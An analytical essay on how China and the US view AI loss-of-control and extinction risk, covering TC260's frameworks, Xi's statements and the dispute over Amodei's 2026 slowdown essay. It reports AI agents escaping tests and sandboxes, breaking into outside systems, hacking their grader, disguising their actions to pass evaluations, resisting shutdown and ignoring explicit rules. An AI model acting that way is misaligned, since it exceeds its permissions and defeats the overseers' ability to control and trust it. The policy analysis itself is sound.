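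The plan's best-known numbers are 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), applies them to the 普及率 (*pujilü*, adoption or penetration rate) of applications such as "new-generation smart terminals and agents". Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home devices and wearables. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Journalists often describe the numbers more broadly, as the New York Times did, as the share of Chinese society that AI is supposed to reach.

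The targets, including the 90 percent one, don't specify whether they refer to people, households, businesses or devices. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, an Australian analysis, also found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. Local governments are setting their own targets anyway. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims for more than 70 percent by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, ordinary phone upgrades could account for much of the increase. The targets are good evidence that Beijing wants AI used everywhere, but a country could meet them without handing many important decisions to AI.

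The plan only partly fits the ordinary-technology view. It treats AI as something to build into the whole economy and calls for it to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". But Narayanan and Kapoor expect the deep changes to take decades, and their case for safety relies on organisations being slow to trust AI where mistakes have serious consequences. A government that sets deadlines for adoption may weaken that caution.

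### Whether China wants AGI or wide adoption

Kyle Chan of the newsletter High Capacity says the leading American labs are trying to build AGI, while the Chinese government mostly wants AI that improves factories, hospitals and public services. People who see AI the second way have less reason to think about extinction, since AI built for tasks like running port cranes isn't going to take over the world.

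Some Western analysts think China has chosen the better goal. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen, McDonald and Burrows, 2026) argues that deploying AI widely matters more than having slightly better models. It cites China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and the 260 hospitals using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Narayanan agrees that a race to AGI is a mistake, because no single capability will produce the economic benefits.

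Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, rejects this contrast, which people sometimes turn into the stronger claim that China doesn't believe in AGI. In an interview transcribed by Geopolitechs, he complained that the media show America reaching for the stars while China does "AI plus". He called his own creation, Tong Tong, "really the first AGI agent". Tong Tong is a simulated child who started in a small room with some toys, moved to an apartment with a simulated family and later went to kindergarten. Few Western researchers would call this AGI, but Zhu obviously believes in the goal.

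Chinese institutions also wanted to build general AI before ChatGPT made that goal popular. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues described work at some 30 Chinese organisations, covering machine learning, brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers. A national laboratory led by Baidu had announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI, and Alibaba's research academy declared in 2021 that it wanted the world's leading general AI model. The State Council's 2017 AI plan sought a "first mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues take this to mean a lead that keeps widening, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. If they are right, the idea of self-improving AI has influenced Chinese planning for years, but they wrote partly to persuade the American government to monitor Chinese AI.

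In April 2023 the Politburo also used the term, calling in a single sentence for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing risks. The term is as ambiguous there as in the five-year plan. Official statements on the subject are cautious, and Geopolitechs reports that this leads some foreigners to imagine a secret Chinese "Manhattan Project".

The claim that China doesn't believe in AGI is therefore false for many Chinese scientists and unproven for the leadership. Chan's more modest claim about priorities is much better supported, but those priorities may have little to do with belief. The United States Studies Centre calls access to advanced chips a key vulnerability for China, and a government short of chips has good reason to emphasise uses that need fewer of them, whatever it expects from AGI.

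### When the tool acts by itself

The obvious objection to treating AI as an ordinary technology is that AI, unlike electricity, can choose what to do next. This objection applies equally in both countries. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is a non sequitur, since a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The post accepts that their policy conclusions may still be correct.

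AI agents already do things nobody asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses this and other 2026 incidents, and warns that similar ones may go unreported even under the European rules. Unreported incidents are a problem for anyone who expects to base rules on experience, because regulators can't learn from them.

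The second part of the objection concerns AI that does AI research. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) says that people might soon build an AI capable of developing its own successor. That successor could then build a better one, and so on, which is called recursive self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement* (Wong) reports that Clark puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. Slow adoption elsewhere would not slow this process, because a lab can put a new model to work on the next one the same day, even if hospitals and factories take decades to adopt it.

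Narayanan replied in the Seoul keynote that "recursive self-improvement" might mean only that an AI tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which software has done for years, or it might mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects AI to be much better at work that a computer can check than at work that requires judgement, and he thinks it is nowhere near the great human feats of scientific creativity. He allowed for a few exceptions, including in mathematics, where AI has since advanced considerably. But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so those successes fit his distinction better than his doubts about creativity.

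Some direct evidence comes from AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, especially when models improve every few months.

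According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents in the experiment ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. This made them worse researchers, which supports the view that AI is far from replacing people. But people who fear a loss of control worry about AI that ignores instructions.

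Narayanan's more basic reply is that a self-improving AI would still depend on the outside world. A new medicine, for example, needs trials that can involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years, and no amount of thinking can replace them. This is a strong argument against sudden abundance but a weaker one against sudden disaster, because releasing a pathogen doesn't require a clinical trial. Against that threat, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on other barriers, such as the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that governments have been reluctant to invest in such defences.

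Narayanan and Kapoor also don't assume that AI will automatically remain a tool. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and fires people would be a catastrophe whether or not the AI was aligned, and that politics must prevent it. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will keep refusing AI that kind of power when a competitor gains by granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable AI to be bad for business, and the record of self-driving cars supports them, since Waymo, the more careful company, overtook Cruise, which lost its licence. They cite social media as a counterexample, because its harms were hard to trace to any product and regulators acted slowly. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because China and the United States are military rivals.

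### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did clearly better at either, their claim that human ability is already close to the limit would be hard to defend. Superhuman persuasion would damage their argument more, because much of their case for control depends on people being able to say no to an AI.

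The forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would also significantly change his assessment if a general-purpose assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether this has happened depends on how reliable an assistant must be to count as working. His team found that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Judged by reliability, agents are still some way from meeting his condition, though a user who tolerates mistakes might say they already meet it.

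Recursive self-improvement would be a more important test of this view. The AI as Normal Technology guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. Adoption figures are a poor test because both sides would expect slow adoption, whether in China or the United States. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, for example, describes a world in which automated research greatly speeds up AI while most of the public hardly notices.

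Observations that would count against the extinction argument are harder to find. The absence of a catastrophe so far means little, because the argument is about systems more capable than today's. But its supporters should become less worried if researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably from its internals, or if agents far better than people at most work ran for years with wide permissions and people caught every serious attempt to evade control. A self-improving AI that stayed within its limits would be stronger evidence, but if the optimists were wrong, people would find that out late.

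## The Chinese government's view that loss of control is a risk to be managed

Chinese officials accept that AI might one day escape human control. They also believe that a capable state can prevent this, and that AI development must continue in the meantime. They share part of Hinton's and Yao's worry but favor a remedy closer to ordinary regulation. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) sums up their view of AI as "a powerful but governable technology".

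Chinese diplomats were talking this way before the current alarm. In July 2023, at the Security Council meeting where Zeng Yi warned of extinction, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humanity to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a huge and obvious danger that everyone ignores. But he also hoped that good rules would turn AI into "Ali Baba's treasure cave". MIRI quotes both men as evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI risk, which seems right, though neither proposed building less AI.

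### Three frameworks in three years

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official thinking has changed. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI.

Version 1.0 has one sentence on AI escaping control, listed under "ethical risks" after discrimination and upheaval in the traditional social order. In TC260's own English text, the danger is that AI will acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, words this more tentatively, as something that "could not be ruled out", which is closer to the Chinese text.

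In September 2025, version 2.0 added an account of how this might happen. AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. This is close to the intelligence explosion that the Peking University computer scientists wrote about. A government that plans to tighten its rules as AI gradually improves might not have time to respond to such a leap. The drafters still thought AI might become self-aware, which China Daily reported in English.

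TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to version 2.0. According to the same Reuters report, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including "AI breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These mechanisms would stop a system automatically or let a person stop it at once.

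Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, and this time the preface discusses loss of control. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models optimise themselves and recursively improve. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Two years earlier, the drafters described a future they couldn't rule out. They now say the acceleration has begun, but they still treat loss of control as an open question.

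In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The equivalent passage in version 3.0 adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), and the new version also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks. This is about as close as the framework comes to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and the added phrase probably refers to something more serious than deepfakes or biased algorithms.

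The commitment to development has not weakened. "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" was a principle in version 1.0. In version 3.0, innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务), while preventing risk is the starting point and the goal. The drafters want regulators to use sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can try new things and make mistakes. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes this style of regulation as "running alongside" (随行伴跑) the developers.

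Regulating a technology as it develops usually works well, since regulators can learn from a crash or a data leak. It works badly for existential risks, which are defined by harm that nobody can undo. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, presents three versions in three years as a sign of agility. That is agile for a government, but annual revisions may be too slow if AI really is accelerating its own development.

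### What legal force the frameworks have

None of the three frameworks is binding. Wen told the state broadcaster CCTV that version 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can also use it as a yardstick for companies. He said companies that follow it may win customers' trust, according to the transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Guidance of this kind tends to become binding in China. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary one from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC, a European project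 that follows Chinese standards, had predicted that new standards would largely follow the framework.

China's finished AI standards and binding rules have so far mostly addressed risks other than loss of control. When Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025, the finished standards they cited covered the labelling of AI-generated content, and the main motive for the binding rules had been to control politically sensitive content. A broader law may follow, because Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on one.

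Officials also admit to gaps in the testing this approach relies on. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, told CCTV that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. This is serious because a regulator that can't tell whether the guardrails work doesn't know when to intervene.

Writers disagree about whom the framework is for. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that TC260 clearly aimed version 3.0 at Western audiences because it also published the text in English. But both earlier versions had official English translations too, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They noted that it appeared at China's annual cybersecurity week and not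 at the UN General Assembly a week later. Version 3.0 appeared at the opening of the same domestic event, according to a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026). The case for a domestic audience is stronger, so the warnings are probably not just diplomacy.

### Xi's speech and the rules for agents

Xi Jinping spoke of forestalling loss of control in his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He also called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Two months later, TC260 included almost the same list, ending with the same clause, in version 3.0's section on preventing loss of control.

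A technical committee raised the issue in 2024, Xi took it up, and the committee then adopted his wording in its own text. Chinese officials pay close attention to such phrases, so an engineer or civil servant who wants to work on loss of control can now cite Xi. That probably protects the subject better than any thought experiment about a paperclip-making AI could. However, Xi did not specify how much development China would give up to keep AI under control, and the rest of Chinese policy suggests it would not give up much.

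Xi made his most concrete commitment in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden met and agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only one way loss of control could kill a great many people, and it didn't require either leader to take a view on superintelligence.

In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies jointly issued more detailed guidelines on agents, according to Reuters. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Since the other risks listed are ordinary security problems, the phrase more likely refers to errors such as an agent deleting the wrong files than to an AI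 takeover.

The rule about users is hard to follow. People use an agent because it makes hundreds of small decisions without asking, and a user who approved each one might as well do the job themselves. If users approve only the important decisions, someone has to work out in advance which ones are important. The agent might also describe its work misleadingly, and TC260 itself cites models that disguised what they had done to get a better evaluation.

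According to Reuters, Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and also envisage outside researchers auditing open models. China has not gone as far as Anthropic, which wants independent monitors inside AI companies.

### A safety institute and a channel to Washington

China founded an AI safety institute in 2025. Its name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, includes both of the government's aims. The institute describes AI governance as "vital to the future of humanity", and its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, whose personal views go well beyond official policy. According to an account from the Carnegie Endowment, leading Chinese thinkers built the institute for themselves. If so, its existence shows that the government was willing to accept it and give it a role abroad, but the government may not share its leaders' fears.

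The September 2026 summit between Xi and President Donald Trump produced a new channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Thorbecke. Xi told Trump there that AI must remain under human control. Thorbecke is sceptical of the channel, noting that the Pentagon's Chinese counterparts declined its call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. The channel would also be used only after something had gone wrong, and Thorbecke would rather have companies and researchers in the two countries exchange information directly.

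Both criticisms are fair, but an AI incident might give China more reason to answer the phone than the balloon crisis did. In that crisis, China would have had to discuss its own conduct with an angry rival. If an American agent were loose in Chinese systems, or a Chinese one in American systems, each government would urgently want to know whether it was an accident or an attack. It would be harder to get a government to report an accident that nobody else had noticed, because doing so would embarrass it and might reveal what its best models can do.

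### Whether the state could pull the plug

In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of her September article, the New York Times reporter Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by simply deciding to "pull the plug", cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. This is Kuo's description, not an official's, but it matches Zhang Jun's stop button and TC260's one-click control.

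State power is a reasonable safeguard against losing control of a model that runs only in Chinese data centres. The Chinese state can cut off electricity and network connections and detain executives, with fewer legal obstacles than a Western government would face. Westerners who assume that nobody would dare to switch off a profitable AI may be generalising from their own countries.

This answer works much less well for a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Chinese companies release many of their models this way. If one proved dangerous, Beijing could order every data centre in China to delete it, but it could not give that order to a company in Brazil or a criminal gang in Cambodia. A blackout would shield China from attacks that arrive over the internet, but it would be enormously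 disruptive and would not stop a pathogen.

TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. The remedies are weak by comparison. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 only called for more careful assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. According to the CCTV programme, version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open models. These might influence Chinese companies but won't deter terrorists.

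Governments could still exert some control over open models, because a copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and the largest models need many expensive chips, so governments could watch the places that have them. Open models are also useful to defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which it had found more useful for the job than the more tightly restricted American models. TC260 also complains, reasonably, that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safety mechanisms. But even if openness helps people find and repair damage, it doesn't give anyone a way to shut down a model that has been copied.

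Even with a closed model, someone has to notice the problem in time, and the model has to obey the shutdown command, which some of the models in TC260's examples did not. Chinese models can evade controls too. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. A shutdown also becomes more disruptive as China approaches its AI+ targets. Turning off the AI that runs ports, hospitals and power grids could itself be a disaster, and officials might hesitate long enough to give a hostile AI the time it needed.

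### What the security minister puts first

On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. Chen runs China's main intelligence agency. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the essay one of the clearest accounts of how China sees the dangers of AI.

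Chen begins with "hostile forces" that use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He writes that such abuse could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He then turns to cyberthreats, including foreign spies' use of AI to collect state secrets and personal data. Reuters reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He also accuses countries that lead in AI of using national security as a pretext for technology controls and monopolising standards.

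He does not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The omission stands out because American AI leaders were warning of extinction that week, and Beijing was dismissing their warnings as "fearmongering".

Chen's priorities partly reflect his job. An intelligence chief is responsible for countering foreign enemies, and a Chinese health minister writing about AI would probably have started with pathogens. Chen's silence on extinction is therefore weak evidence of what he believes, and even weaker evidence of what Xi believes. The order of his concerns is more informative, because it matches the order in which China has made binding rules. China regulated political content first, years before anyone drafted anything about AI seizing power.

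Sheehan and Singer connect loss of control to political stability when they describe the fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A computer scientist would see a bot that spreads rumours and a model that copies itself onto foreign servers as very different dangers, but a party that intends to stay in charge would see both as things in China that it does not control. On this reading, officials can be sincere about loss of control while still putting political stability first, because they see loss of control partly as an extreme case of political instability. Chen's essay can't confirm this interpretation. A binding standard with penalties for releasing models that resist shutdown would be good evidence that the government had begun to treat loss of control as a priority in its own right.

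### How officials in both countries have talked about it

Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) provides a baseline from just before version 1.0. The two collected public statements about extreme AI risk by officials, senior academics and company experts in both countries. For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), then added terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). Durgin translated statements that had no English version. They followed a similar procedure for the United States.

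The study concluded that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape control. But it covered only statements that acknowledged such risks, so it could not have found that most officials were unconcerned. It describes its approach as neither systematic nor comprehensive, and it doesn't count how many officials held each view. It shows that the worry existed in both countries in 2024, but doesn't show how common it was.

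The paper's passages on safety and security quote seven Chinese statements and five from American debates. Four of the Chinese statements come from scholars, three from TC260 and none from a named politician. Two of the TC260 statements are about illegal or politically unacceptable content. In the third, TC260 tells companies to be cautious with AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Three of the American statements come from members of Congress, including Representative Don Beyer, who said that even a one in a thousand chance of "the end of humanity" was too high to ignore.

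Since then, China's leaders have become more explicit. Wasil and Durgin noted that China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute, but a year later it had one. Xi now speaks regularly of keeping AI under human control.

President Trump's statements have been less consistent than the Chinese government's. On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released version 3.0, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'", September 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed", November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations", November 2026). Chinese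 officials would agree on the need for careful management, but not on opposing regulation.

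## The view that extinction warnings serve American interests

Some Chinese commentators accept that AI could be dangerous but distrust the Americans who say so. They think the remedies Americans propose would mostly keep China behind. This suspicion became an open dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in the same essay for the world to slow AI down and for Washington to keep advanced chips away from China.

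### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts, the first of which had 172 million views.

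Amodei published his essay four days later. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he had called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That would be a disaster, though well short of extinction, and he expected the damage to grow from there only if AI became more powerful without proper safeguards.

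He proposed three steps, none of which meant halting the training of new models:

1. Outside evaluators, such as the American testing organisation METR, get an employee's level of access inside each frontier company, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses.
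3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Beijing objected to what Amodei wrote about China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed his call for a slowdown the same day.

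The Global Times replied on 13 September with a commentary that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Chinese version, which appears in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), opens by saying that the proposal seemed to promote 反内卷 (*fan neijuan*, "anti-involution"), the term Chinese officials use for their own campaign against ruinous competition. The idea of slowing down would therefore have sounded respectable to a Chinese reader, but the commentary presents that respectability as a disguise.

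When a reporter asked about the essay the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". In the reply reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he didn't say whether China would slow down if the Americans did.

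Stan reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay as proof that America seeks "technological hegemony". This report is doubtful, because ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) connects the ministry's remarks to a separate American complaint about distillation, the training of one company's model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### How a safety plan can work as containment

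The Global Times followed its commentary by publishing *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report quoting three Chinese experts. Technology commentator Xiang Ligang found Amodei's essay contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

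The Chinese case is stronger if it rests on how Amodei's plan would work rather than on his motives. Amodei wanted any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If that lead is 12 months, American companies can spend up to 12 extra months on safety before China catches up. If chip controls delay Chinese companies by another six months, the Americans can spend up to 18. The additional six months for safety would therefore come from holding Chinese companies back. If the plan worked, Chinese companies would never get ahead, even if everyone involved cared only about safety.

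A global agreement could have the same effect. If every country promised to improve its AI at the same moderate speed, whoever was ahead at the signing would stay ahead. Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in another Global Times report that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

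Recent history makes Chinese suspicion easier to understand. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, American chip controls grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the computing power it needs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which for a time barred all foreign organisations and citizens from using them. Hu Dingkun (2026), in *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites this as an example of America restricting its best models in the name of 安全 to create a "technology gap" (技术鸿沟). Since 安全 means both safety and security, Hu's accusation covers safety rules as well as export controls.

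Hu also quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the biggest AI risk facing America was China taking the lead, not safety or unemployment. A Chinese official who heard this in July would have had some reason to read Amodei's September essay as more of the same. But Hu doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, and ends by asking the two countries to manage its risks together.

Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua, argues that calls for safety and calls for advantage have become hard to tell apart. For example, Americans would ask for chip controls whether they feared a careless Chinese lab or wanted to sell more software. Beijing can therefore infer almost nothing about their motives from the request.

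The Global Times' third expert, Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, says that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation. Governments protect strategic infrastructure, so AI companies can gain a lot by describing AI in frightening terms.

One weakness of the containment argument is that Amodei's first two steps would slow down companies in democracies. If Washington adopted those steps and dropped the chip controls, China would catch up faster than it does now. Whether the plan holds China back therefore depends on which parts governments carry out. Chinese critics can reasonably expect Washington to carry out only the part that hurts China, because chip controls were already American policy and President Trump did not want to slow American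 companies down.

### Western critics with similar suspicions

American critics have made related accusations. When Amodei published an earlier essay in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made the same comparison as the Global Times, three months earlier.

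According to the marketing theory, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may attract investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. That objection resembles LeCun's worry that regulation would leave a few companies in control of AI.

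Others say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. After the 2023 pause letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. This criticism is about priorities, so the more likely extinction is, the weaker it becomes.

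Some American accusations contradict the Chinese one. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argues that Anthropic uses export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" to win support for regulation that would entrench its own position. On this account the threat from China is an excuse for safety regulation, the reverse of the Global Times's view that safety is an excuse for holding China back. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), from the American left, argues that the industry uses the race with China to escape regulation altogether.

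These critics agree that the companies are acting in their own interests, but disagree about what the companies want. They explain the same behaviour as a plot for regulation, against regulation or against China, so the behaviour is weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

### Two governments dismiss the warnings

President Trump responded to the slowdown debate on 13 September, a day before Guo did. He compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who describe things that will not happen, and said that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the same day that Congress would not lead the effort to regulate AI safety. Trump made his "hoax" remark on 14 September.

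Trump denied that the danger was real, whereas Guo objected to how people were talking about it and to the confrontation that came with such talk. The Chinese standards committee published its own warnings about catastrophic AI risks that day. China's official position, at least as stated, was closer to Amodei's view of the danger than Trump's was.

The Global Times itself took AI risk fairly seriously. Chen Qingrui's report criticised Trump and Johnson for putting competition with China ahead of safety, and warned that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. To show that AI was exceeding its developers' limits, the report cited Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had got into outside systems without permission in four incidents. The newspaper therefore accepted Anthropic's account of the problem but rejected its solution. In 2023 it had also published Zeng Yi's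 warning of human extinction, which was not tied to a chip ban.

Trump's remark counts against the view that extinction warnings serve American interests. If the American government saw the warnings as useful against China, its president would hardly call them a hoax. American officials can defend chip controls by talking about the race, as Bessent did, without convincing anyone that AI might kill everybody. The warnings may serve particular American companies, but the government was treating them mostly as a nuisance.

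### What a motive can and cannot show

Amodei's commercial interests are a reason to check what he says against other evidence, but they don't show that he is wrong. Much of that evidence comes from people who gain nothing from Anthropic's success. Coxon had just left the company and was attacking it. Andrew Yao signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a prohibition that would ruin the plans of every leading American lab. Neither Yao nor Zeng has any obvious reason to help America contain China, and American marketing alone can't explain why Chinese scientists give the same warnings.

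Motives matter much more when somebody has to accept a remedy than when they are judging an argument. Beijing can judge the argument about loss of control by reading it, but it would have to trust American companies to slow down when they said they would. Amodei's evaluators might help, because they would be inside the companies and could report cheating, but American evaluators would probably not reassure Beijing much. Amodei writes that it is difficult to verify that authoritarian governments comply, and the Chinese government has the same problem with American companies.

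One way to judge a speaker's sincerity is to ask what they would give up. Amodei offered to let outsiders watch Anthropic's work, whatever China did. Puel calls this the first time a lab had committed to acting alone, though the measures were modest. But Amodei would not give up the American lead, and he presented his plan as a way for companies to do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The offer is decent evidence that he means what he says about safety, but it gives China little reason to think he would treat its interests as equal to America's.

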